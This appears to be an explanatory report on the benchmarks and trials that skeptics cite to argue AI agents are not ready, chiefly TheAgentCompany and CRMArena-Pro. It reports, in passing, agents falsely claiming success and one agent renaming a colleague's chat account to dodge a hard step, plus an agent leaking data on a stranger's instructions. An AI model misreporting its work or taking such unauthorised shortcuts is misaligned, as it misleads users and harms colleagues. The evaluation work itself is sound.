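# Empirical studies cited by skeptics to show that AI agents are not ready

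## What the critics claim and how the studies test it

An AI agent is a language model that acts in several steps through tools such as a web browser, a terminal or a payment system, and that receives the result of each step before it produces the next. Towards the end of 2024 the large AI companies began to announce agents as their next product. Around January 2025 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote that the first agents might "join the workforce" that year, a forecast that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2025), in *AI Agents have, so far, mostly been a dud*, held against the industry that summer. Critics like Marcus think that agents are not ready for the work their makers describe. Much of the evidence in the dispute comes from five studies:

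- Xu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *TheAgentCompany*, gave agents 175 office tasks in a simulated software company, and the best agent in their results, running Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, finished 30.3% of them.
- CRMArena-Pro, a 2025 benchmark from researchers at the software company Salesforce, tests agents on sales and service tasks in a simulated customer-relations system, where the agent either gets everything in one message or has to ask for part of it.
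- Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, a randomized trial by the nonprofit METR, found that 16 experienced developers took 19% longer on tasks for which they could use AI tools.
- Anthropic's *Project Vend* put the model Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025, and the shop lost money.
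- The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI, consists of 240 freelance projects that took people 29 hours on average, and Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, give a top score of 4% as of February 2026, for Claude Opus 4.6.

All five started with models from 2024 and 2025, and the companies have since brought out successors to every one of those models.

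### What an agent is

A chatbot's user decides what to do with the text it produces, but some of an agent's text requests actions that a program outside the model carries out. To book a flight, for example, the model writes a request to open an airline's website, the program opens the page and sends back its contents, and the model writes a request to click on a date. This continues until the flight is booked or some limit stops the loop. The software developer Simon Willison (2025), in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, defines an agent as a model that runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal. He had earlier gathered 211 definitions of the word on Twitter, and this variety may explain why people arguing about whether agents work so often misunderstand each other.

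The scaffold, or harness, is the program outside the model. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes it as the system that processes inputs, handles tool calls and returns results. The scaffold also holds the agent's standing instructions and any long-term memory. In Project Vend, the scaffold gave Claude web search, an email tool, a chat channel to its customers and control over prices. It also gave Claude a place to keep notes, because the shop's full history would have exceeded the amount of text the model can process at once.

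The scaffold, which is the software around a model, can make a large difference to an agent's score. Xu and colleagues ran OpenAI's GPT-4o in two scaffolds, and it finished 8.6% of their tasks in one and 4.0% in the other. An agent's result therefore depends on both the model and the scaffold, and a better scaffold might raise the same model's score.

AI systems can fall between a chatbot and an agent. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues at the AI company Hugging Face rank systems by how much the model controls what the program does. At the lowest level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At higher levels, the model chooses between branches of the program, then picks a tool and its settings, then controls which step comes next and when to stop. At the highest level, it writes and runs new code. Willison's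 *Building effective agents* recommends a 2024 essay by Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang of Anthropic that draws a simpler distinction, in which a workflow follows a path that programmers set in advance, while an agent directs its own process.

Autonomy, the extent to which an agent acts without a person approving or checking its steps, also depends on how people use the system. Cursor, the code editor that developers mostly used in METR's trial, has an agent mode that can search and edit files, run commands and debug a program without constant input. That makes it an agent by any of the definitions above. But in the trial, developers wrote the prompts, read the output and accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Because developers were directing Cursor, the trial is only indirect evidence about what an agent can do alone.

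### Three meanings of "not ready"

People who call agents "not ready" can mean different things. They may mean that agents cannot do most of the work people want to give them (the completion claim). They may mean that an agent succeeds at a task one day and fails at it the next, so nobody can rely on it (the consistency claim). Or they may mean that people who use agents get no more done than they would without them (the usefulness claim).

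Benchmarks mostly test the completion claim, and their averages are poor evidence about consistency. In TheAgentCompany, for example, the agent completed 53 of 175 tasks, or 30.3%. If it would complete the same 53 every time, a company could hand over those tasks and keep the rest. If each task instead came out right about three times in ten, the average would be the same, but the company would have to check the result of any task it handed over. To tell these cases apart, researchers have to run the same task many times, and they report the chance that all k attempts succeed as pass^k. As late as February 2025, Mitchell and colleagues knew of no rigorous work on how consistent agents are.

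Completion rates do not settle the usefulness claim either, because usefulness also depends on how long the agent's work takes to check. An agent that fails 70% of the time could still save its user hours if a glance is enough to tell a good result from a bad one, while one that succeeds 90% of the time could slow its user down if checking its work takes longer than doing the work. Testing the claim requires comparing the work people do with the tools to the work they do without them, as METR did.

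### A benchmark, a trial and a demonstration

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed rule for scoring them. In one task of TheAgentCompany, the agent has to get a server running for JanusGraph, an open-source database. Short Python programs then check whether the agent copied the code repository, whether it built the software, and whether the server is running. The agent completes a task only if it passes every checkpoint, so copying and building the software without starting the server would count as a failure. The completion rate is the share of tasks the agent completes. The grading programs mostly inspect what has changed on the computers, which matters because agents sometimes wrongly report success. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that says it has booked a flight, where the test is whether the reservation exists in the database.

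Automatic grading makes it easy to repeat a benchmark with each new model, but it restricts the choice of tasks. Xu and colleagues admit that their tasks are fairly straightforward because a program has to be able to grade them. They also lacked the resources to test the tasks on human professionals, so there is no human completion rate to compare with the 30%. In the Remote Labor Index, people instead judge whether the agent's work is at least as good as the freelancer's.

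A randomized controlled trial assigns people or tasks to conditions by chance. If developers chose when to use AI, they would use it on the tasks that suit it, and those tasks might have gone quickly anyway. In METR's trial, developers listed real tasks from their own projects, and a simulated coin flip determined whether they could use AI on each one. One task was to fix a function that splits text into sentences but returned an extra sentence for every punctuation mark in phrases like "HAPPY BIRTHDAY!!!". The developer expected the repair to take an hour without AI and 45 minutes with it. The coin flip ruled out AI, and the repair took 24 minutes. Nobody can know how long the same repair would have taken with AI, so one task can't show the effect of the tools. Over 246 tasks, though, chance differences between tasks tend to cancel out, so comparing the two groups gives an estimate of that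 effect.

A confidence interval is the range of effect sizes compatible with the data at a stated level, usually 95%. METR (2026) gives an interval of +2% to +39% around the 19% slowdown with AI. The data from early 2025 are therefore compatible with a slowdown too small to notice or one of more than a third, but they fit badly with a speedup. In a second experiment, which METR began in August 2025, developers returning from the original trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. That interval includes zero, so even the direction of the effect is uncertain. METR puts little trust in this later estimate because some developers now refuse to work without AI or hold back the tasks on which it would help them most. A confidence interval covers only chance variation, so it does not account for the bias in a sample that is missing the keenest users.

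Project Vend is a live demonstration, without a comparison group or repeated runs. Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI safety, let Claude run one shop and recorded what happened. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, the agent replied only that it would keep the request in mind. The advantage of a demonstration is that it turns up failures like this one, which few benchmark designers would have thought to test for. Project Vend also gives loose evidence for the consistency claim, because Claude announced that it would end its discount codes and was handing them out again within days. But nobody can tell from one shop how often an agent would make such mistakes, or which of them a different scaffold would have prevented.

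### What the critics conclude

Marcus has relied on these studies more openly than most. When METR's trial came out in July 2025, Marcus (2025), in *BREAKING NEWS*, called it shocking because coding was the example he always gave of a good use of generative AI. He wrote that if the finding was general and replicable, it was a serious blow to the technology's flagship use. METR's second experiment has since produced weak evidence of the opposite.

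Around the start of August 2025, Marcus reviewed AI agents in general. He cited TheAgentCompany, through the news site Futurism, for failure rates of 70% on some tasks. The 70% is actually the share of all tasks that the best agent left unfinished, and the other agents did worse. He concluded that nobody should trust current agents with a calendar, let alone a credit card.

Part of his argument is that a task with many steps offers many chances for error. The best agent in TheAgentCompany took about 27 steps per task. If an agent got each step right 99% of the time and could never repair a mistake, it would finish a 27-step task 76% of the time. At 95% per step, it would finish 25% of the time. The assumption about repairs is too harsh, since an agent sees the result of each step and can try again, but the calculation shows how a model that gives good single answers can still do poorly on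 a whole task.

Marcus also explains why he thinks agents fail. In a post from early 2025, he argued that nobody can build reliable agents without first solving hallucination, the tendency of language models to make things up. By the summer he doubted that language models would ever be a sound basis for agents, because in his view they mimic the words people use in doing a task without understanding the task. He expects agents to become one of the great time-savers eventually, but built on something other than language models. The five studies support his view of the agents of 2024 and 2025, but they cannot establish that language models will never do better, since each study tests particular models at a particular date.

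Press reports were often cruder. Tech.co's *A Fake Company Staffed Only With AI Agents Was a Total Disaster* cited Claude's 24% score, then the best in TheAgentCompany, as proof that AI could not run a business. Xu and colleagues had given each agent one task at a time, with coworkers played by another language model, and had not asked any agent to run a business. The article also misreported the roughly 30 steps Claude needed per task as 30 tasks per job, which made the cost of about $6 per task look far worse than it was.

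In *Why Didn’t AI “Join the Workforce” in 2025?*, the writer and computer scientist Cal Newport quotes Marcus and reaches much the same verdict. His example is OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, a commercial product that spent fourteen minutes trying to select a value from a drop-down menu on a real estate website. He treats programming as the exception and complains that no other kind of work got an equivalent of Anthropic's and OpenAI's coding agents, Claude Code and Codex.

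Some of the firmest warnings against giving agents real permissions do not depend on these studies. Mitchell and colleagues, who wrote before four of the five studies appeared, argue that the risk to people grows with the control they cede. One of their cases is an agent that follows a malicious stranger's instructions and leaks confidential information. They would stop at semi-autonomous systems, in which people keep some control. According to the legal blog Inside Privacy, the International AI Safety Report 2026 raises a related concern, that people have less chance to step in before an agent's failure does harm. Willison is happy to use agents as tools but calls agents as replacements for staff "science fiction", arguing that an AI system, unlike a human employee, cannot take responsibility for a mistake. A higher completion rate would not address his objection, and it might increase the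 risk that worries Mitchell and colleagues if people cede more control to a system that usually works.

### The same results as signs of progress

Critics cite these studies for their low scores, but the researchers who ran them tend to be more hopeful and point to how fast the scores have been rising. Current scores are what matter when deciding whether to give an agent a credit card today, though the improvement is more relevant to Marcus's doubts about language models themselves.

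Xu and colleagues found that newer models were becoming more capable and cheaper to run, but warned against inferring from their benchmark that any whole job was in danger of automation. Becker and colleagues had preliminary evidence that autonomous agents using Claude 3.7 Sonnet could often get the core of a task right in several of the trial's projects, but left out documentation or tests or broke the style rules. Those attempts would probably count as failures under an all-or-nothing rule like the one in TheAgentCompany. Becker and colleagues called them immense progress over the AI of one or two years before. One of their participants, in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, likewise wrote that the models had become much more capable since he took part in February 2025.

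Anthropic made the most optimistic prediction. It wrote that it would not have hired Claude to run the shop, but that AI middle managers were "plausibly on the horizon" because better tools and instructions could fix many of the mistakes. Anthropic sells Claude and so has an interest in this prediction, which needs to be tested with the better tools in place.

Brand and Burnham, who work with the research institute Epoch AI and did not build the Remote Labor Index, take a more guarded view of it. They expect agents to become more useful as scores on the index rise, mainly as assistants for isolated tasks. But they think even a very high score would not amount to full automation, because each project comes with a complete brief and the agent never has to go back and forth with a client. They expect that people would instead delegate more of the execution and spend more time planning and checking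 the AI's work.

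## TheAgentCompany: office tasks in a simulated software company

Xu and colleagues, most of them at Carnegie Mellon University, built TheAgentCompany because people disagreed widely about what AI could do at work. Some expected it to automate most human labor within a couple of years, while others doubted that language models can reason at all and expected them to affect only a small minority of jobs. The researchers attributed this disagreement partly to a lack of objective tests of everyday office work. Their benchmark simulates a software startup in which an agent works as an employee.

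### The company

The agent works from a Linux computer that stands in for an employee's laptop, with a browser, a code editor and a terminal. From there it can reach four internal websites, each running open-source software that resembles a familiar commercial product:

- GitLab holds the company's code and its technical wiki, as GitHub might.
- ownCloud stores documents and lets employees edit them, like Google Drive.
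- Plane tracks open issues and work schedules, like Jira.
- RocketChat carries messages between employees, like Slack.

Researchers can run the whole company on their own machines and reset it, so that every agent starts from the same state.

TheAgentCompany gives the agent 17 simulated colleagues. Each has a name, a role and usually some projects, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet writes their replies on RocketChat. Some tasks require the agent to get information from them that the instructions leave out. In one case, the agent had to arrange a meeting between Emily Zhou, who was free on Wednesday and Thursday, and Liu Qiang, who was free only on Thursday. It got both to agree to Thursday at 10:30. In another, it added up a department's equipment requests, found that they exceeded the budget and negotiated with a colleague to reduce them.

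An agent might fail a task because the model playing a colleague made a mistake. Xu et al. checked 41 tasks involving simulated colleagues for such cases and found one, which they traced to an ambiguous role description and fixed.

### Where the tasks come from

TheAgentCompany chose which jobs to imitate using O*NET, a US Department of Labor database of occupations and their tasks. It estimated the total value of each occupation's work by multiplying the number of workers by their median salary. General managers, registered nurses, software developers and financial managers all ranked high. The paper excluded nursing because it requires physical work, and a software company seemed a good setting for the rest.

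The tasks themselves are less closely tied to the labor market. Xu and colleagues drew on O*NET's task lists, their own experience of such jobs and brainstorming with language models, and they favored concrete tasks with a clear test of success. Twenty people spent about 3,000 hours writing and checking the 175 tasks, or about 17 hours per task. Ten working software engineers contributed to the 69 software tasks, while the team relied on two senior professionals for the 56 tasks in administration, human resources and finance. The researchers admit that tasks written largely from introspection may differ from what companies need done.

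### One task from instruction to grade

In one project management task, the agent has to wrap up a sprint (a short period in which a software team works through a list of issues) for RisingWave, a database for streaming data. The agent must move the unfinished issues to the next sprint in Plane and message the people responsible for them. It must then download the code, run a script that measures how much of it the tests cover, upload a report to ownCloud and revise it after feedback from a simulated project manager.

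The task has five checkpoints worth eight points in total. In Xu and colleagues' example, the agent earns four points. It moves the issues (2 out of 2 points) and sends the messages (1 out of 1). It downloads the code but fails to run the script (1 out of 2). It never produces the report (0 out of 2), so there is nothing to revise (0 out of 1).

Since it missed some checkpoints, the task counts as unfinished in the completion rate. The benchmark also has a score that gives partial credit:

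score = 0.5 × (points earned / points possible) + 0.5 × (1 if the task is fully complete, otherwise 0)

The sprint task therefore scores 0.5 × 4/8 = 0.25. An agent that earns three of four points on another task scores 0.5 × 3/4 = 0.375, and would score 1 with the fourth point. Unfinished tasks always score below 0.5. This seems reasonable for office work, where a report that never reaches the manager is of little use.

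In 51 of the tasks, the grading programs can use Claude 3.5 Sonnet to judge the work if a keyword search is inconclusive. In the first version of the benchmark, the same model was also the best agent and played all the colleagues. The researchers defend this by saying that the judgments are simple and that three to five people reviewed and tested the graders. Any advantage Claude gained was too small to keep Google's Gemini from overtaking it later.

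Rigid grading programs may be a bigger problem. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Self-Evolving Agents*, ran their own agent on all 175 tasks and complained that some graders reject valid solutions reached by an unexpected method. They also found ambiguities and small factual errors in some task descriptions. They have a stake in this criticism, since looser grading would raise their score, and they give examples rather than a count. Still, flaws in the benchmark probably caused some of the failures in the published results.

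### Results

In the first version of the paper, from December 2024, the best agent used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and finished 24.0% of the tasks, or 42 of 175. A later version added Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at 26.3%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 30.3%. The two newer models also ran in a newer release of OpenHands, the open-source scaffold that the researchers used for most of their tests, so the scaffold as well as the models may have contributed to the improvement of six points, or 11 tasks.

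Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged about 27 steps and $4.20 per task, including the tasks it failed. That comes to about $14 per finished task, not counting the cost of checking which tasks were finished. The older and cheaper Gemini 2.0 Flash finished only 11.4% of tasks, but at $0.60 per attempt it cost about $5 per finished task. It averaged 40 steps, partly because it sometimes got stuck in a loop or explored the company's websites aimlessly. These figures don't include the discounts that AI companies offer on repeated text, so the actual costs could be lower.

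Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 30.3% of the tasks and scored 39.3% with partial credit. That score is the average of the completion rate and the share of points earned, so the agent must have earned about 48% of the points on an average task (2 × 39.3% − 30.3%). Yang and colleagues credit the same agent with 361 of 776 checkpoints, or 46.5%. Their figure pools all the tasks, so tasks with many checkpoints count for more.

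The 53 finished tasks, which earned full marks, account for most of the 48% score. The other 122 must have averaged only about 26% of their points, so the agent was not close to finishing most of the tasks it failed.

GPT-4o scored 4.0% in OWL RolePlay, compared with 8.6% in OpenHands. OWL RolePlay is a scaffold that divides the work among several agents, and it also used o3-mini, a smaller OpenAI model. Its main agent hands web browsing to a separate agent, which often ran out of steps before finishing. The main agent then revised the plan and sent the browsing agent out again, but the browsing agent often could not get back to where it had stopped, because many websites keep the same address while their contents change.

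Results also varied a lot with the type of work. These are the numbers of tasks that the leading agents of the two versions finished:

| Type of work | Tasks | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software development | 69 | 21 | 26 |
| Human resources | 29 | 7 | 10 |
| Project management | 28 | 10 | 11 |
| Administration | 15 | 0 | 2 |
| Data science | 14 | 2 | 2 |
| Finance | 12 | 1 | 1 |
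| Other | 8 | 1 | 1 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro finished 38% of the software tasks but only three of the 27 tasks in administration and finance, although most people would find the software tasks harder. Xu and colleagues suspect that AI companies have concentrated on coding, which has prominent benchmarks and plenty of public training data, whereas administrative and financial records mostly stay inside companies. This explanation is plausible, but it doesn't fit the human resources results well, since personnel records are private too and Gemini 2.5 Pro finished 34% of the human resources tasks.

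Another possible explanation for the weak results in administration and finance is ownCloud. Gemini 2.5 Pro finished nine (13%) of the 70 tasks that require the site and 44 (42%) of the other 105. Administration and finance involve a lot of spreadsheets, forms and scanned documents, so the agents may have struggled more with the office software than with the work. The published results do not break down each type of work by website, so the two explanations are hard to separate. The groups are also small enough that two or three more successes in finance would change how it compares with other types of work.

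### How the agents failed

Agents had trouble with ownCloud partly because the site opens with a welcome pop-up, which a person would close by clicking the "x" in the corner. OpenHands gave the model a text description of each page instead of an image, and the agent often failed to close the pop-up and got no further. OWL works with images and had less trouble with the pop-up, but it clicked the wrong things more often, got lost in complicated pages and finished none of the ownCloud tasks.

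In *Coding Agents with Multimodal Browsing are Generalist Problem Solvers*, Soni, Li and colleagues (2025), who include two of the benchmark's creators, tested whether better visual input would help. They extended OpenHands so that the model received a screenshot of each page with a labeled box around every button and link. They also added a viewer for files such as PDFs, a web search tool and a reminder every ten steps to review the plan. With these changes, Claude 3.7 Sonnet finished 30.9% of the tasks, up from 26.3%. The changes were tested together, so the share of the gain due to the screenshots is unknown. The agent still had trouble with ownCloud. In one task, it had to find drinks_survey.pdf there and tell the HR manager the three most popular drinks, but it got stuck in a loop and never found the file.

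Agents also stopped too early. In one task, the agent asked a simulated colleague, Alex, whom it should introduce itself to next. Alex suggested Chen Xinyi, who he said was on the frontend team, but the agent treated the task as finished without writing to her. (Alex seems to have been wrong about her team, since the staff list has Chen Xinyi as the human resources manager. His mistake did not cause the failure, but it suggests that the simulated colleagues are less reliable than the check of 41 tasks implies.) Soni and colleagues saw the same problem with their improved scaffold. An agent asked to copy all issues marked "In Progress" from Plane to GitLab stopped after copying only some of them.

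In the best-known failure, an agent could not find the person it needed to question on RocketChat, so it gave another user that person's name. Xu and colleagues list this under "deceiving oneself", as a case of an agent inventing a shortcut to skip the hard part of a task. In a real company, an employee would have found their account renamed, and the questions would have gone to the wrong person. This is worse than getting stuck on a pop-up, which changes nothing in the company. The researchers do not report how often agents did such things, so the episode shows little more than that they can happen.

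### What the 30% supports

The benchmark is fairly good evidence for the completion claim about the agents of early 2025, because even the best one failed most of the tasks despite clear instructions. The exact figure of 30% is much less reliable.

One problem is that the benchmark has no human completion rate. People completed every task while testing it, so all the tasks are possible. But nobody recorded how often a person succeeds on the first attempt, and the time the work takes is given only as a range of ten minutes to several hours. The researchers put traps into some of the administrative and human resources tasks that could catch human testers as well as agents, so a typical employee would probably score below 100%, by an unknown amount.

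The 30% figure also depends on the mix of tasks. Software development makes up 39% of the benchmark and is one of the types of work agents do best. If all seven types in the table counted equally, Gemini 2.5 Pro's completion rate would be 23%. No single mix is correct, but a company with a lot of paperwork and few programmers should expect less than 30% from the same agent.

Other features of the benchmark bias its results in opposite directions, and nobody has worked out the net effect. Its instructions are clearer than those real managers give, and it leaves out creative work such as thinking up a new product or designing a system's architecture. Both would make agents look better than they are. The rigid graders and text-only browser make them look worse, and Xu and colleagues tried only two scaffolds, so they may have missed one that suits the tasks better.

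The researchers warn against drawing conclusions about whole jobs because they did not try to cover all the tasks of any occupation. This warning applies to skeptics as much as to enthusiasts. An agent that finishes 38% of a set of software tasks might change how developers spend their day without replacing any of them, and a low score in finance does not show that accountants' jobs are safe.

### Headlines about a company staffed by AI

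The staff list may have led to headlines like Tech.co's, about a company staffed only by AI agents. The list includes the agent, with "All" as its role, responsibilities and projects. But the agent was given one task at a time and did not choose what to work on, and the company had no customers or money to lose. It would have been more accurate to report that an AI agent completed 42 of the 175 tasks it was assigned.

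The reporters may still have been right about AI companies. An agent that fails at three quarters of individual tasks would presumably do worse if it also had to decide which tasks needed doing. But TheAgentCompany did not test this. Project Vend, in which Claude ran an actual shop, comes closer to testing it.

The consultant Kieran Gilmurray retold the story of the renamed user on his podcast and took the benchmark to confirm that human adaptability and social skills remain essential at work. The benchmark has no human scores, so it cannot confirm this, though he may well be right. It does show that these agents were bad at some tasks that involve talking to colleagues, but Gemini 2.5 Pro finished 29% of the tasks that require RocketChat, close to its overall rate.

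### Later scores

Researchers have since raised the completion rate well above 30%, partly by using newer models and partly by changing the agent's tools. In *TheMCPCompany* (2025), Esfandiarpoor, Bach and colleagues at Brown University and Microsoft replaced the browser with tools that act on the company's websites directly. With such a tool, an agent can send a message with a single command instead of opening the chat page and finding the right box. The researchers tested three arrangements: a text-based browser as before, a search function for finding suitable tools among more than 18,000, and a short list of the right tools for each task.

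Yang and colleagues instead gave their agent a memory. After each part of a task, a second agent checked the work and recorded what succeeded as a procedure for later use. The agent practiced three times on 18 of the benchmark's tasks, without human help, and then attempted all 175 without updating its notes. The paper came out in July 2026, but the work first appeared in October 2025 as *Learning on the Job*.

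| Source | Date | Model | What the agent worked with | Tasks finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | December 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Text-based browser | 24.0% |
| Xu and colleagues | Later version | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Text-based browser | 30.3% |
| Soni and colleagues | June 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Screenshots and file viewer | 33.1% |
| Esfandiarpoor and colleagues | October 2025 | GPT-5 | Text-based browser | 40.0% |
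| Esfandiarpoor and colleagues | October 2025 | GPT-5 | Search for tools | 42.3% |
| Esfandiarpoor and colleagues | October 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1 | The right tools for each task | 48.0% |
| Yang and colleagues | October 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Memory from 18 of the tasks | 41.1% |

The rows are not strictly comparable because Esfandiarpoor's team rewrote task descriptions and grading programs to suit agents that use tools, and Yang's team had GPT-4o play the colleagues.

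GPT-5's 40.0% is probably the fairest comparison with the original results, because the model still had to use a text-based browser. It suggests that newer models had become better at the work itself. The interface also mattered a great deal. Claude Opus 4.1 finished only 31.4% of the tasks with the browser but 48.0% with a short list of the right tools, so a large part of its failures came from the websites or from not knowing which action to take. Such a list is also a hint about how to do the task, and no real employer could provide one for every assignment, so the 48.0% is better understood as a ceiling for that model than as what a user would get. When Opus 4.1 had to search for its tools, it finished 39.4%.

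Costs also fell. GPT-5 averaged $0.85 per task when it searched for tools, or about $2 per finished task, compared with $14 for Gemini 2.5 Pro in the original tests.

The agent with a memory had practiced on 18 of the tasks, which could have raised its score. But even if it finished all 18, it must have finished at least 54 of the other 157, or 34%. That is still slightly better than the 33.1% that Soni's team achieved, and the agent used what Yang and colleagues describe as a lightweight model. They also tested it on 12 hard tasks it had not practiced on. Its score with partial credit was 23.7% without the memory and 33.4% with it, so at least some of what it had written down helped on new tasks. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 2% on the same 12 tasks, but that comparison is less informative because Yang and colleagues had picked tasks on which strong models such as Sonnet 4 scored almost nothing.

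These higher scores may not carry over to more complicated workplaces. Esfandiarpoor and colleagues added 17 tasks in Microsoft Azure, a cloud computing platform. GPT-5 and two Claude models completed nine of the ten simple tasks, such as deleting a particular virtual machine. No model completed more than one of the seven harder tasks, such as repairing a broken application. The agents tended to assume that a fault had its most common cause, and they often did not check whether their repair had worked. Seven tasks are too few to give a reliable success rate, but the large gap suggests that TheAgentCompany is easier than some of the office work it simulates.

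No frontier model released in 2026 appears to have a published score on TheAgentCompany. The newest models in the table, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, came out in August 2025. As of 31 May 2026, the project's own collection of results had not been updated since 11 November 2025, according to OpenTrain, a website that tracks the code behind AI papers.

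## CRMArena-Pro: sales and service tasks in one message or several

Some tasks in TheAgentCompany required the agent to question a simulated colleague, but there was no version of those tasks that gave the agent all the information at the start, so the results don't show how much having to ask questions lowered the scores. *CRMArena-Pro* (Huang, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2025) gave agents the same tasks in both forms. The researchers work at Salesforce, which sells customer relationship management (CRM) software. A CRM system is a shared database of a business's customers and their orders, complaints, emails, phone calls, price quotes and unfinished deals. Employees use it to look up a customer's history, decide who should handle a complaint or see which salesperson sells the most.

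### Two invented firms

Real companies rarely publish their customer records, so the researchers had OpenAI's GPT-4o invent two firms. One sells to other businesses and has 29,101 records, and the other sells to consumers and has 54,569. They loaded both sets of records into working Salesforce systems. The first firm's records include 5,686 emails and 4,033 phone call transcripts, but only 153 customer complaints, which Salesforce calls cases.

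The benchmark has 19 types of task from customer service, sales and price quotation, and Huang and colleagues sort them into four skills:

- Workflow execution (two types) means applying a written rule to decide which employee should get a new case or a new sales lead.
- Policy compliance (four types) means checking something against the company's rules, such as whether a price quote breaks the discount policy.
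- Textual reasoning (five types) means finding an answer in articles, emails or call transcripts.
- Database querying (eight types) means retrieving records and calculating with them, for example to find the month with the most complaints about a product.

Each task type has 100 questions per firm, or 3,800 in all. The agent has two search tools, one for precise database queries and one for keywords. Salesforce's launch post, *Evaluate LLM Agents for Enterprise Applications with CRMArena-Pro*, describes agents that fetch or update records, but these tools can only read them. The benchmark therefore tests whether an agent finds the right answer, and a wrong answer cannot damage anything. Most answers have to match exactly. Prose answers are scored by their word overlap with a reference answer, so the "success rates" include some partial credit.

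Salesforce calls the tasks "expert-validated". Twenty professionals, all daily Salesforce users and most in sales, each spent about an hour in one of the two systems, tried up to five tasks and rated how realistic the system looked. The researchers report that 66.7% of experts found the business firm's data realistic or very realistic, compared with 62.3% for the consumer firm. Each firm had only ten experts, so these are probably percentages of individual ratings rather than of people. The researchers do not report how many tasks the professionals solved, so this benchmark also lacks a human score to compare with the agents'.

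### The same question in one message or several

In one database task, a manager wants to know which service employee had the lowest average handle time over the past four months, among those who handled more than one case. In the one-message version, the question comes with the company's definition of handle time. It runs from when a case opens to when it closes, and cases that one employee passed to another do not count.

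Suppose Ana closed her only case in one hour. Ben received three cases, closed two of them in three and five hours, and transferred the third, which took 13 hours. Carla closed two cases in five hours each. The right answer is Ben, with an average of four hours. An agent that overlooked the minimum number of cases would pick Ana. An agent that applied the minimum but counted the transferred case would calculate an average of seven hours for Ben and pick Carla.

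In the version with several messages, another language model plays the manager. It receives the full question, the definition and a persona (one is "quality-focused"). It is instructed to reveal information gradually and to open questions about staff with a phrase like "best performing agent". Its first message might ask only who performed best in the past four months, which could mean the most cases closed, the fewest transfers or the shortest handle time. The AI agent has to ask which one the manager means, then how the company measures it and whether there is a minimum number of cases. The conversation ends when the simulated manager considers the question answered.

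Both versions of the tasks require the same searching and calculating, often in many steps, and differ only in whether the agent has the necessary information at the start. Several news reports misunderstood this comparison. TechRadar's *Surprisingly enough, it seems some AI agents aren't quite up to scratch* described the easier version as single-step tasks. MarTech's *Study shows AI agents struggle with CRM and confidentiality* and Slashdot's *Salesforce Study Finds LLM Agents Flunk CRM and Confidentiality Tests* contrasted simple tasks with multi-step ones.

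### Results

Huang and colleagues tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Meta. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did best overall, with these scores in percent:

| Skill | Business firm, one message | Business firm, several | Consumer firm, one message | Consumer firm, several |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workflow execution | 83.0 | 54.5 | 90.0 | 40.0 |
| Policy compliance | 41.0 | 27.0 | 42.0 | 25.8 |
| Textual reasoning | 34.7 | 20.7 | 36.2 | 19.8 |
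| Database querying | 57.6 | 38.3 | 64.9 | 35.9 |
| All four | 54.1 | 35.1 | 58.3 | 30.0 |

According to the paper's abstract, leading agents succeed about 58% of the time in one turn and about 35% over several, and most reports repeated those two figures. But the 58% is for the consumer firm and the 35% is for the business firm. Within the same firm, Gemini 2.5 Pro's success rate fell by 19 points (business) or 28 points (consumer), so the 23-point gap between the headline figures doesn't match the drop at either firm.

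Both figures are also for the best model. Most of the models failed more than 65% of multi-turn tasks, the failure rate that PPC Land, a marketing news site, reported for agents. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick scored 14.9% for the consumer firm.

The overall averages give each skill the same weight, so the two routing tasks together count as much as the eight database tasks. This raises the one-message scores, because the agents did best at routing. If all 19 task types counted equally, Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores of 58% and 54% would fall to about 55% and about 51%.

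The high score for workflow execution reflects a narrower skill than the name suggests. In a lead-routing task, the agent receives a customer's state and a rule with three parts: find the sales territory that includes the state, choose the salesperson there with the most accepted quotes, and break ties in favor of whoever has the fewest open leads. Gemini 2.5 Pro could follow such rules fairly reliably. It did much worse when it first had to find the relevant rule in the company's articles, which most of the policy tasks required.

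### Why the scores fell

The researchers read 20 conversations in which Gemini 2.5 Pro had failed. In nine of them, the agent never obtained all the information it needed. In one, the simulated user made a mistake. They do not say what went wrong in the other ten, and some of those may be tasks that the agent would have failed anyway, since it failed more than 40% of them in one message. Models that asked more questions also tended to score higher. This fits the idea that asking is what the weaker agents lack, though better models may simply do both things better. (A later section covers the more general decline of language models over long conversations.)

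The simulated user withholds two kinds of information. Real users do forget to say which quarter or product they mean, and an agent that doesn't ask will fail them. But the simulated user also withholds the company's own rules, such as the definition of handle time and the policy for routing cases. An employer would normally explain such rules to a new employee or write them into an agent's standing instructions. The routing tasks depend almost entirely on these rules, which may be why Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on those tasks fell from 90% to 40% for the consumer firm. The drop is therefore probably larger than a company would see if it had set up its agent properly.

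Some models, however, scored higher over several messages on the two types of task that customers themselves would bring: answering a question from the company's articles and identifying a product they had bought. GPT-4o scored 12.2% in one message and 20.2% over several, while the smaller Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 6.9% and 26.1%. Perhaps the extra messages let these models correct a poor first answer.

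The simulated user is another weakness. It made one error in 20 conversations, a sample so small that the 95% confidence interval for its error rate runs from almost zero to about 25%. The simulator's instructions also contain a faulty example, in which the original question is who has the *shortest* handle time but the user asks who has the *longest*. A simulator that copied this mistake would lead a competent agent to the wrong answer.

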